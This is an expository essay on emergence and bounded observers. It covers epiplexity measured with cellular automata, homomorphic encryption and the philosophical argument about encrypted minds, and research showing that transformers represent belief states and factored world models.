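Suppose a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains 100 gliders and nothing else. Recording the state of every cell takes a million bits. Listing only the 500 live cells, at 20 bits per position, takes 10,000. Listing the gliders takes 20 bits each for position and 4 for direction and stage of the cycle, or 2,400 bits, plus a short definition of a glider. Moving each glider 100 cells along its diagonal predicts the grid 400 steps ahead, unless some of them collide. If collisions make the prediction wrong in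 50 cells, listing those cells adds 1,000 bits. The total is then 3,400 bits plus the definition, still far fewer than listing every live cell would take.

Dennett didn't think there was a single right way to trade brevity against error. One observer may prefer a very short description with many mistakes, and another a longer one with few. They may even follow different patterns in the same data, and both patterns can be real.

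His test considers the length of a description but not the time needed to use it. Without a time limit, the best description may not mention gliders at all. The shortest way to specify a crowded grid after a million steps may well be to give a simple starting pattern, the rules of Life and the number 1,000,000. A reader would then have to run all million steps to find the gliders in that grid.

### A two-part code with a deadline

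Finzi and colleagues add the missing limit. They consider programs that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability of any possible data, and generate samples with those probabilities. Among these programs, P* is the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where X is the data. The total is the length of a two-part code. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term for P* is its time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to an observer with T steps.

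For the thousand tosses of a biased coin, the epiplexity is about the 10 bits that state the bias, plus a fixed amount for the program that uses it, and the time-bounded entropy is about 811 bits. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because "every string is equally likely" is a short program, and they have the largest possible entropy. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has very little of either. (The output of a good pseudorandom generator comes out like the fair coin.)

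More time can never make the total longer, since any program that met the old time limit also meets the new one. But more time can shift bits between the two parts, in either direction. An observer with more time might find new structure in what had looked like noise, which raises epiplexity. Or it might be able to run a simple program that used to be too slow, which lowers epiplexity.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They measure what a network has learned by the number of bits needed to encode its training. Counting the bits in its weights would overstate this, because a huge network has the same number of weights however little it has trained.

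The simpler of their two methods uses an older idea called prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first item of training data using the network's predictions, which takes fewer bits the better the network predicted the item. Both then train their networks on the item and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has all the data and a copy of the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the trained network would need to encode the same data from the total sent gives an estimate of the bits needed to describe the network alone. On a graph of the network's loss (its prediction error in bits) during training, this estimate is the area between the curve and its final level.

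Suppose the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per item to 0.6 over a million items. The area is half of 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 200,000 bits. If the loss makes the same drop within the first thousand items and then stays flat, the area is only 200 bits, because there was little to learn. If the loss never drops, the area is zero.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result may not be an upper limit, and it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run in time. Their second method, requential coding, fixes both problems. A student network trains on data generated by a teacher network, and the sender uses bits only for the difference between the two networks' predictions at each step. This produces an actual program with a known running time, but the method takes two to ten times as long as the first.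 The first method usually gives figures several times larger, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly. With either method, they train networks of many sizes for different lengths of time and keep the one with the shortest total code for each computing budget.

### Three rules, 48 steps

Their main experiment on automata used rules 15, 30 and 54. For each rule, they generated random rows of 64 cells and ran the automaton for 48 steps. They then trained a language-model network on 100 million tokens of this data to predict the final row from the first. They counted only the bits needed for the final rows, since the first rows were purely random.

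Rule 15 produced little epiplexity and little entropy because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled, and on a ring the whole row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this shift quickly, which left nothing more to learn.

On rule 30, the networks made no progress. They predicted the final rows no better than chance, so the time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produced moderate entropy and high epiplexity. Its loss kept falling slowly as the computing budget grew, which suggests that the networks kept learning more regularities.

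The three programs that generated the data differ only in the eight bits of the rule. For an observer with unlimited time, the final rows contain no information beyond the first row and those eight bits. The differences appear only for an observer that can't run the rule 48 times.

They also depend on the task. In a separate experiment with only eight steps of rule 30, the networks predicted the later row from the earlier one as accurately as possible, but they fell short of the best possible accuracy when predicting the earlier row from the later one. Researchers believe rule 30 is hard to reverse, though nobody has proved it.

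In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row. The loss settled at h bits per row, the lowest possible, because the hidden bits can't be inferred before the result is seen. To reach that loss, the network has to determine, as it reads each cell of the result, which of the 2ʰ possible starting rows are consistent with the cells read so far. The computation needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tested every candidate. The epiplexity also rose with h, as long as h was small enough for the networks to learn the task. The program that produced the data only ran the rule and deleted some bits, so the network needed a procedure for inferring those bits that was not part of the process it was modelling.

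The patterns in rule 54 don't seem to be exact macrostates like the ones for rules 146 and 184. The coarse-grainings listed for rule 54 in the two searches map it to rules 0 and 255, which make every cell 0 or every cell 1. Those coarse-grainings couldn't have produced a loss that keeps falling. The networks presumably found something closer to Dennett's gliders, patterns that save bits but get some cells wrong.

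### When the short rule wins

Finzi and colleagues also used Rule 54 to study how an observer stops needing the patterns it has learned. They compared a network that had to predict the final row directly with a looped network that could run the automaton step by step, producing each intermediate row and feeding it back in as the input for the next.

With small budgets, the direct network did better than the looped one, probably because the looped network lacked the computing power to go through all the steps. As the direct network's budget grew, its total code got shorter and its epiplexity rose. Finzi and colleagues interpret this as the network learning to recognise more kinds of moving structure and more of the ways they collide. Past a certain budget, the looped network suddenly did better, and its total code length and epiplexity both dropped. It had likely learned the rule itself, which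 takes very few bits to state, and was applying it repeatedly.

So epiplexity first rises with computing power and then falls. Observers with a moderate amount of computing power have the longest models, because those with less miss most of the patterns and those with more don't need them.

A lookup table is the clearest example of how a longer model can save time. For a block of seven cells, the table gives the block's state seven steps ahead for each arrangement of the 21 cells that can affect it. Getting the same answer from the rule means updating 19 cells, then 17, and so on down to 7, for a total of 91 updates. The table replaces these with one lookup, but it takes 15 million bits to store, while the rule takes eight. A catalogue of gliders and collisions is much shorter than the table and covers longer stretches of time, but its predictions can be wrong.

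An observer with unlimited time gains nothing from the table or the catalogue. Everything in them follows from the rule, so adding it to the model would only make the model longer. Higher-level patterns help with compression only if the observer lacks the computation to work out the consequences of the lower level. Finzi and colleagues give chess as another example. The rules are short, and with a huge amount of computing, a short program that searches every line of play would be unbeatable. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, needs a network with millions of parameters because it has to choose a move in reasonable time.

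A list of gliders is a lossy summary of the grid, since it leaves out much of the grid's state. The model that predicts what gliders do can be many times longer than the rule, even though it neither contradicts the rule nor goes beyond it. On the three questions, the exact cells are only partly recoverable from the patterns, and the patterns are sufficient only for approximate predictions. The patterns are derivable from the rule in principle, but the observer that needs them most has no time to derive them, so it has to learn them from examples.

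The observer was never told the rule, but being told would make its learned patterns unnecessary only if it also had time to run the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) raises a similar issue for markets. A simulator of financial crises can teach a risk model a great deal, even if the simulator is a fixed program with no randomness, because the model sees only the results. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the results given that code can collapse, though this requires enough time to run the code. Rule 54's code is eight bits long, and receiving it saves the learner about eight bits. A learner that can't run 48 steps in time still needs its catalogue.

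### How far the result reaches

Finzi and colleagues turn the rule 54 result into a general definition of emergence, which compares two observers, one with much more time than the other, on boards of growing size. The system counts as emergent if both observers need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the one with less time needs a longer model to predict many steps, and this difference grows without limit as the board grows. They expect the Game of Life to satisfy this definition but haven't proved it. Small changes to Life's rules can destroy its interesting behaviour, so a proof would have to depend on the details of those rules and would probably be hard. Their evidence that any system fits the definition comes from the rule 54 experiment, which used finite rows and so can't establish what happens as the size grows without limit.

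Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This guarantees very little epiplexity, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. Any larger amounts, such as those they report for text, are estimates made with neural networks.

Those estimates depend on the kind of network, the training method and how thoroughly the researchers have tuned the network. Finzi and colleagues think the resulting errors are mostly too small to change which of two data sets ranks higher. But their comparison shows that the choice of network can matter a great deal. If they had tried only direct networks on rule 54, they would not have seen the drop.

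The time limit in these experiments is also looser than it sounds. Running 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates. By the paper's accounting, a network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even one with a million parameters performs two million operations to predict a single token. An ordinary program could simulate the whole row many times in that time. Taken literally, the definition minimises over all programs that meet the time limit, including this simulator, so the true epiplexity of all three data sets must be tiny at these budgets, and even rule 30 would show no randomness.

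The experiments measured how much structure there is for an observer that has to be a certain kind of network and has to find its program by training. The definition allows for this, because one can restrict it to a particular class of programs, but the restriction changes what the results show. A direct network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it probably lacks successive steps rather than total computing power. The experiment with rule 54 supports the claim that *some* limits on computation make long, pattern-based models worthwhile, but it doesn't show that a limit on total running time was enough here.

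Epiplexity also measures how much an observer has learned, regardless of whether it is useful, so a network could have high epiplexity because it learned structure irrelevant to its intended task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the moves written either before or after the final position. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that saw the position first were better than the others at judging who was ahead, but only about equally good at solving chess puzzles.

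They expect the sudden drop to be uncommon outside toy worlds. With natural data, more computing power should normally reveal more structure, because no simple program for generating the data becomes usable with only a little more power. They estimated the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small images at the same compute budget. Text had the most, and more than 99% of the information in the images looked random to the networks. With vastly more computing power, a short program might replace all of these models by simulating the physics that produced the data, but they think no observer that could physically exist will ever have that much.

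An embedded agent has a further reason to rely on learned patterns. The networks trained on rule 54 ran on computers far faster than the automaton they were predicting. The machine inside the Game of Life can't simulate its surroundings cell by cell as fast as they change, so it can't use the short rule to see ahead, but it can still use its knowledge of how gliders move.

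## A computation hidden by encryption

The networks trained on rule 30 learned no pattern in its final rows, but an ordinary program could have predicted those rows by running the rule. Cryptographers design functions whose output should look random to every efficient program. If a computer uses such functions, someone can know its complete microstate and the laws it follows and still be unable to find out what it is computing.

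### A million bits from a seed of 256

A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The string's Shannon entropy, which ignores computing time, is at most k because the seed determines the string. The generator is secure if no polynomial-time program (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of k) can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such program can read the start of the string and guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

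Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the time-bounded entropy of the n-bit output (the part that looks random to them) is more than n − 2 − nε bits, where ε is the greatest advantage any polynomial-time program has in telling the output from coin tosses. The epiplexity (the length of the observers' best model) is at most nε bits plus a constant. Roughly, a program that could compress the output could also tell it from coin tosses, because coin tosses don't compress.

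A million-bit output generated from a 256-bit seed has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. If ε were one in a billion, the time-bounded entropy would be above 999,997.999 bits, and the epiplexity would exceed the constant by at most a thousandth of a bit.

These figures only illustrate the theorem, which is asymptotic and describes what happens as seeds get longer. For any fixed length, a program can try every seed in a fixed number of steps, which counts as polynomial time. But at a billion billion seeds per second, trying all 2²⁵⁶ would take more than 10⁵¹ years, so the practical question is whether a much faster method exists. The theorem also assumes that secure generators exist. Cryptographers can build them from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that such functions exist.

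A million bits are normally more than enough to determine which seed produced them. But if the generator is secure, someone who has only those bits cannot feasibly reconstruct the seed.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so it can hide a whole computation while it runs, whereas a generator hides a fixed seed. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple scheme that uses only ordinary arithmetic.

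The key is a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, we add it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. The sum is called a ciphertext. To decrypt it, we divide by 101. The remainder is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

| Bit | Multiple of 101 | Even number | Ciphertext | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707 | 6 | 714 | 7 |
| 0 | 1,212 | 4 | 1,216 | 4 |
| 1 | 909 | 2 | 912 | 3 |

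Adding the two encrypted 1s gives 714 + 912 = 1,626. Its remainder is 10, which decrypts to 0. A sum of two encrypted bits decrypts to 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and to 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two encrypted 1s gives 651,168, with a remainder of 21, which decrypts to 1. A product decrypts to 1 only if both bits are 1. These two operations, together with a constant 1, are enough to build any logic circuit, so a computer without the key can still run a program on the ciphertexts.

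The remainders grow with each operation. If we multiply 651,168 by 714, the remainder should be 21 × 7 = 147, but this is more than 101, so it wraps around to 46 and decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Gentry showed how to avoid this problem in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*. A scheme can run any circuit if it can run a slightly extended version of its own decryption circuit under encryption. The computer receives an encrypted copy of the key, wraps a noisy ciphertext in a second layer of encryption, and decrypts the inner layer without removing the outer one. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise.

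Anyone could find a key as small as 101 by trial and error. Real keys are far too large for that, and the small added numbers protect them from a faster attack. Without those numbers, an attacker could recover the key by computing the greatest common divisor of 707 and 1,212, which is 101. Adding them changes the values to 714 and 1,216, whose greatest common divisor is 2, so the method fails. The scheme is secure if nobody can efficiently find a large hidden number from a list of its near-multiples.

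### The Game of Life under encryption

Suppose someone encrypts every cell of a 100 by 100 Life grid with a secure scheme, and a computer updates the grid under encryption. The computer's memory holds 10,000 huge numbers, which change at every step. Anyone with the key can see whether the grid contains a glider, but no known efficient procedure does better than guessing without it. An observer without the key can't tell when the grid has returned to an earlier state, because the same bit can have many different ciphertexts.

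The observer can still predict the microstate, which is every number in the computer's memory, by repeating the computer's additions and multiplications, without knowing whether there is a glider. This is the reverse of the argon gas, where the pressure was easy to predict but the paths of the atoms were not.

The hidden grid is also an exact macrostate. Decryption maps many sets of ciphertexts to the same grid, and decrypting before applying the rules of Life gives the same result as updating the ciphertexts under encryption and then decrypting. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the same property of their coarse-grainings. The grid is therefore enough to predict its own future. No observer can recover the ciphertexts from the grid, because it leaves out the random numbers, and an efficient observer without the key cannot derive the grid from the ciphertexts.

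Whether the microstate determines the grid depends on what else is in memory. A single ciphertext isn't enough to identify the key. If the key were 89, dividing 714 by it would leave a remainder of 2, which decrypts to 0. But 1,216 would leave 59, which is too large for a fresh encryption, so the two ciphertexts rule out 89. A long enough list of fresh ciphertexts normally leaves only one possible key. If no such list remains in memory, the present state may fit several grids.

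### From a hidden grid to a hidden mind

The encrypted program could also simulate a human brain. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson credits this thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker and imagines hiding the only key in another galaxy. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2025) turns it into an eleven-step argument.

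She begins with the possible states of physics, of minds and of reality as a whole. Reality might include more than anyone inside the universe can detect, for example if the universe is a simulation. She uses "mental states" mainly to mean what each mind believes. Many of her steps also apply to the hidden Life grid, which has no mind.

| Step | Taylor's claim | Does it hold for the hidden grid? |
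|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The state of reality determines both the physical state and the mental state | Yes, with the grid in place of the mental state |
| 4 | Each physical state has exactly one mental state | Yes, if the ciphertexts fit only one key |
| 5 | A program on a digital computer can be conscious | Not needed |
| 6 | Homomorphic encryption can be secure, even against quantum computers | Needs the same assumption |
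| 7 | A conscious program is still conscious under encryption if the key is nearby | Not needed |
| 8 | Moving the key far away changes nothing | Yes, because the ciphertexts stay the same |
| 9 | Destroying the key changes nothing | Yes, if the ciphertexts still fit only one key |
| 10 | No efficient procedure gets from the physical state to the mental state | Yes |
| 11 | Either mind exceeds reality, or reality exceeds physics | Only with a further premise about facts that an observer can know |

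For step 7, Taylor imagines a company that runs simulated workers under encryption and decrypts their finished work. The work might include papers about consciousness, and she doubts that an encrypted simulation could produce such papers without anyone being conscious. For step 8, she imagines moving the decryption key one centimetre at a time until it is a light year away, and argues that it would be strange for consciousness to disappear at some particular centimetre. For step 9, she argues that a mind can't depend on a distant event that makes no difference to its behaviour.

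If these steps are right, the encrypted mind knows what it is experiencing, but nobody could efficiently work this out from the present physical state. Someone with a record of the whole past could look back to when the key was created and read it there. Taylor replies that a mental state shouldn't depend directly on the distant past, only on traces that remain.

Step 11 is a trilemma. The first option is that nobody could efficiently compute the mental state from the full state of reality, even with all of reality's computing power. On Taylor's account, mind would then exceed reality. The second is that reality has more computing power than physics, just as our universe could simulate a Game of Life and break codes that its inhabitants found secure. The third is that reality contains information that physics omits, such as high-level facts that exist alongside the microscopic ones. Taylor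 finds the first option the least intuitive. She tentatively accepts that one of the other two is right, and either would make strict physicalism false.

### Objections and replies

J Bostock, commenting on Taylor's post, finds it most intuitive that mind exceeds reality, and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents efficient to compute. Another commenter asked why polynomial time matters so much. Taylor answered that some process, probably a fairly efficient one, produces her experiences, and that any hard computation that gets done has to happen somewhere.

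The computation happens on the encrypted computer. Running the hidden program takes more work than running it openly, but far less than breaking the encryption. Only an outsider without the key would have to break it to find a glider in the hidden grid, and the glider is there whether or not anyone does. If the same is true of a hidden mind, the trilemma is much weaker, because there is no missing computation to explain.

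Bostock also suggested that an observer who found the right abstractions could build the same causal model from encrypted states as from ordinary ones. Taylor replied that finding those abstractions would itself be intractable. A second commenter added that someone studying an ordinary brain can watch its inputs and outputs and compare its states at different times, but that all of these look random under encryption.

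Another objection compares the hidden mind to a rainbow. The physical state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks, and nobody concludes that rainbows exceed physics just because calculating their appearance from that state may be infeasible. Taylor replied that it isn't clear the calculation is infeasible. Turbulence, for example, is hard to predict, but its present pattern is easy to read from the microstate. She added that if rainbows were as hard as encryption, her trilemma would apply to them too. She seems right about the difference in difficulty, but the objection still stands, because a physical state can determine a fact that nobody can efficiently compute from it.

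If encrypted minds are possible and keys can be as long as the message, any string of bits contains every possible mind, given a suitable key. But 256-bit keys can decrypt a million-bit record in at most 2²⁵⁶ ways, a minute fraction of the possible million-bit texts. A short key that turns the record into a coherent history is therefore very unlikely to do so by chance. A commenter on *Celene's thoughts on consciousness* responded to a similar worry, that decryption might do part of the mind's computing. The commenter argued that if a key is easy to check, people could find it by making many separate guesses, which doesn't resemble the computation that a mind performs.

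Adele Lopez thought that consciousness was a distraction, and proposed a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and reasons about them. Taylor agreed that her own main concern was beliefs. The example of the hidden Life grid requires neither consciousness nor beliefs, and it shows that a microstate can determine a macrostate that a bounded agent can't derive from it. Even if the grid is only a lossy summary of the microstate, an agent with the full microstate but no key couldn't produce that summary.

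### Reading the answer from inside

With a suitable encryption scheme, an outsider can compute facts about the hidden grid without being able to read them. For example, anyone can run a glider-counting program on the ciphertexts, but the count comes out encrypted.

Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a more extreme version by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, which lets her encrypt but not decrypt. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with the same public key, and has the simulated Alice read the emails. If the simulation is conscious, she has now read them. But she can't get the contents out without an exponentially long computation. Running everything backwards would return her to the outside world, but she would forget what she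 had read.

Vanessa Kosoy replied in the comments that Alice would experience nothing inside the encryption unless she knew the decryption key. On Kosoy's theory, a program is running only if different outputs would mean a different physical history, judged by the agent's own knowledge. Without the key, Alice can't predict how her possible outputs would affect the ciphertexts, so by this test her program isn't running. Kosoy offers this only as an informal sketch. Oddly, it makes whether a program runs depend on what someone knows, even though a keyholder could decrypt the same results either way.

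According to Gottesman, derivability depends on where an agent is as well as how much computing power it has. The simulated Alice can easily read an email that a much more powerful computer outside the simulation can't. But she may have no access to the ciphertexts that make up her world, in which case she couldn't derive her own macrostates from its microstate either.

### Hidden computations without a designer

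Everything so far has depended on someone choosing an encryption scheme. The argon gas also hides its past, but an observer fails to recover it for lack of precision and storage. There is no cryptographic barrier, because in classical physics running the laws backwards takes no more work than running them forwards. Rule 30 is closer to encryption, since researchers believe it is hard to reverse. If they are right, a very simple law can hide information without anyone designing it to do so. But rule 30 hides an earlier row of cells, whereas homomorphic encryption hides a second process that continues to run by its own rules.

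A more speculative candidate comes from the AdS/CFT correspondence in physics, where a theory of a universe with gravity and a theory without gravity on that universe's boundary describe the same physics, and a "dictionary" translates between them. In *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (2019), Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani used pseudorandom quantum states to study how hard the dictionary is to compute. According to *Quantum Pseudoentanglement* (2022), their work suggests that computing it might take exponential time even on a quantum computer, but the argument requires a black hole. Aaronson proposes that for the inside of a black hole, the dictionary is a kind of homomorphic encryption. The boundary state contains everything about the interior, but in scrambled form. Brakerski raises the same possibility in *Black-Hole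 Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* (2022).

If this is correct, some facts in nature could be determined by others without being derivable from them, even if no one designed it that way. But the argument relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it concerns universes with a negative cosmological constant, which ours doesn't appear to have. Aaronson notes that physicists don't yet know how to construct a boundary description for a universe like ours.

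One of Taylor's commenters said that brains are already encrypted in effect, because we don't know how they work. The comparison is weak, since researchers can stimulate a brain, watch what it does and find regularities. An agent outside a securely encrypted system would find none, so it could never learn the hidden macrostates from observation. The macrostates that agents do learn leave detectable patterns in their observations, so a cryptographic barrier between those macrostates and the microstate is unlikely. The agents may still lack the time or the data to derive those macrostates from physics.

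## Neural networks trained on data from a known source

Unlike securely encrypted data, most data contain patterns that a network can learn. But nobody knows the full process that produced them, so it is hard to say what the network has found. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the process themselves. Finzi and colleagues did so with cellular automata and measured how much their networks had learned. The researchers in this section instead wanted to find out what a network had learned, either by reading the numbers inside it or by training it on a new task.

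### Hidden states and beliefs about them

A hidden Markov process has a set of hidden states, which are the microstates here. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but never the states.

A belief state is the set of probabilities that an observer who knows how the machine works should assign to its hidden states, given the symbols so far. These probabilities form a row of numbers, η. For each symbol x, there is a table T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

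Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple example. A machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Its three hidden states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random next". An observer who starts with no idea where the machine is, and then sees 1, 0 and 1, should update as follows:

| Symbols seen | 0 next | 1 next | Random next |
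|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first 1 could have come from the "1 next" state, with probability 1/3, which leaves the machine in "random next". It could also have come from the "random next" state, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which leaves the machine in "0 next". Dividing both by their total of 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3. The 0 that follows could have come from either of these states, with probability 1/3 each, so the new beliefs are equal. Only the "1 next" state could then have emitted the last 1, so from that point on the observer always knows the machine's state.

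A causal state groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same definition, and Shalizi and Moore's macrostates are causal states in this sense. In the first, third and fourth rows of the table, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the three pasts belong to different causal states because they give different probabilities for later symbols. Pasts that lead to the same belief always share a causal state, and pasts that lead to different beliefs can also share one if the machine has several hidden states that behave identically.

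### Two hidden states and infinitely many causal states

The observer of that machine soon knows its hidden state exactly, but an observer of the simple nonunifilar source, a standard example, keeps losing track of the state. "Nonunifilar" means that the current state and the emitted symbol don't determine the next state. In state A, the machine always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and moves to A, with equal probability.

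A 0 therefore means that the machine is now in A. If a 1 follows, A and B are equally likely. If another 1 follows, the machine may have stayed in A (probability 1/4), moved from A to B (1/4) or stayed in B (1/4). Dividing by the total of 3/4 gives 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. After n 1s in a row, the probability of A is 1/(n + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2n + 2). The second probability takes the values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on without repeating, so each value of n gives a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many.

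The best predictive state here is the number of 1s, which is a coarse-graining of the past, not of the hidden state. The hidden state is either A or B, so a coarse-graining can only keep the two apart or merge them, and neither gives the count. The machine can be in B after three 1s or after thirty, and the observer should make different predictions in the two cases even though the machine's microstate is the same. If something in the world records the past, such as the observer's notebook, then the count is a function of the microstate of the machine and notebook together.

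The count also takes more memory than the hidden state, even though it predicts less well. Over a long run, the hidden state has an entropy of 1 bit and the count has about 2.7 bits. Uncertainty about the next symbol would average 0.5 bits for someone who could see the hidden state, compared with 0.678 bits for someone who knows only the count. As Shai and colleagues point out, generating data typically takes a much smaller mechanism than predicting them. Unlike with rule 54, unlimited computation wouldn't help here, because the observer can't see the hidden state.

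The count gives only probabilities for the hidden state, such as a 3/4 chance of B after three 1s. The count predicts the future as accurately as the entire past does, but less accurately than the microstate would. It is easy to compute from the past but can't be computed from the present hidden state alone.

An agent with finite memory can't count forever, but it loses little by stopping early. An agent with one bit of memory could record only whether the last symbol was a 0, which would raise its uncertainty from 0.678 to 0.689 bits per symbol. With two bits, it could count up to three and treat all higher counts as three, which would bring it within a thousandth of a bit of the best possible prediction. The memory limit forces this agent to group its possible histories into macrostates.

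### Reading beliefs out of a transformer

Shai and colleagues tested whether networks trained only to predict the next symbol develop internal belief states. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes each symbol through a series of layers, which all read from and add to a list of numbers called the residual stream. Their transformer was tiny, with four layers, 64 numbers in the residual stream and a limit of ten symbols at a time.

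Their main source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each letter moves the belief towards one corner. The possible beliefs after many letters therefore form a fractal, with three clusters that each contain three smaller clusters, and so on.

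After training the network, Shai and colleagues fed it every possible sequence and recorded the 64 numbers from its last layer. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the three correct probabilities. Plotting the sums reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004 on probabilities between 0 and 1.

A regression that combines 64 numbers might fit a pattern that isn't really there. As a check, the regression was fitted on a random 20% of the sequences and tested on the rest, and the error was about the same. When the beliefs were shuffled so that each sequence had another sequence's belief, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually.

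However, a test using Mess3 can't distinguish a network that stores beliefs from one that stores only its next prediction, because the beliefs and the next-letter probabilities can each be calculated from the other with a linear formula. A second source avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. This source has five hidden states and leads to 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same next-symbol probabilities.

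The regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer of the network trained on this source, but it could from all the layers together. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of points in the network with the distances between the corresponding correct beliefs, and got an R² of 0.95 (the share of variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect). When they used distances between next-symbol probabilities instead, the R² was only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction, presumably because they would matter for later ones.

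A network can predict the same source perfectly without a linear map being able to read its beliefs, as in a hand-built transformer that Shai and colleagues mention. They also acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether their networks update beliefs by anything like Bayes's rule. Their sources were also very small. For a board game or a language, a belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in compressed form.

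### Updating all at once

Bayesian updating processes symbols in order, because the right change for each symbol depends on the belief before it. A transformer's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in a sequence, processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single attention layer can instead start from the best belief before any symbols arrive, calculate a correction for each symbol as if it were the only one, and add up the corrections.

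In one version of Mess3 they used, each state has a 70% chance of persisting, a 15% chance of moving to each of the others, and a 60% chance of emitting its own letter. Suppose the network receives A and then B. A correct update gives the three states probabilities of about 32%, 51% and 17%. With separate corrections, we start with 33.3% for each state. The A from one step ago adds 14.7 points to the first state and takes 7.3 from each of the others. The new B adds 26.7 points to the second state and takes 13.3 from each of the others. The result is about 35%, 53% and 13%.

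Piotrowski and colleagues found this distorted pattern in trained networks. After the attention layer, the residual stream contained the fractal that their formula for separate corrections predicts. Attention to earlier symbols faded by the predicted factor at each step back, almost regardless of which symbols they were. The architecture determined the form of this fractal, but the next part of the network, which processes each position separately, reshaped it into something close to the correct beliefs about the source.

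### Ten dimensions instead of 242

Many worlds consist of parts, and an agent can save a lot of memory by tracking each part separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one. At every step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 symbols, and the symbol's label didn't show that it had parts. A belief about all the combinations of hidden states has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 free dimensions, while five separate beliefs have a total of 5 × 2 = 10.

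The trained networks used about ten dimensions. Eleven accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The subspaces for the five parts were also nearly at right angles to one another. The main networks had 120 numbers in their residual stream, too few for 242 dimensions, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain why they used so few dimensions.

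When the parts are independent, keeping a separate belief about each one loses no information. To study a case where it does, the researchers replaced some of the symbols with random ones. For example, suppose two hidden bits are equally likely to take any of their four combinations, and an observer sees a symbol that means "both are 1" but has a 50% chance of being noise. Each bit is then 1 with probability 0.75. Multiplying these gives about 0.56 for both being 1, but the correct figure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Separate beliefs miss the correlation between the bits, which arises because the symbol is either right about both or uninformative about both.

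The networks still began by factoring. At every noise level, their representations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they slowly expanded and recovered the information they had been losing. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward describing the world in parts, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

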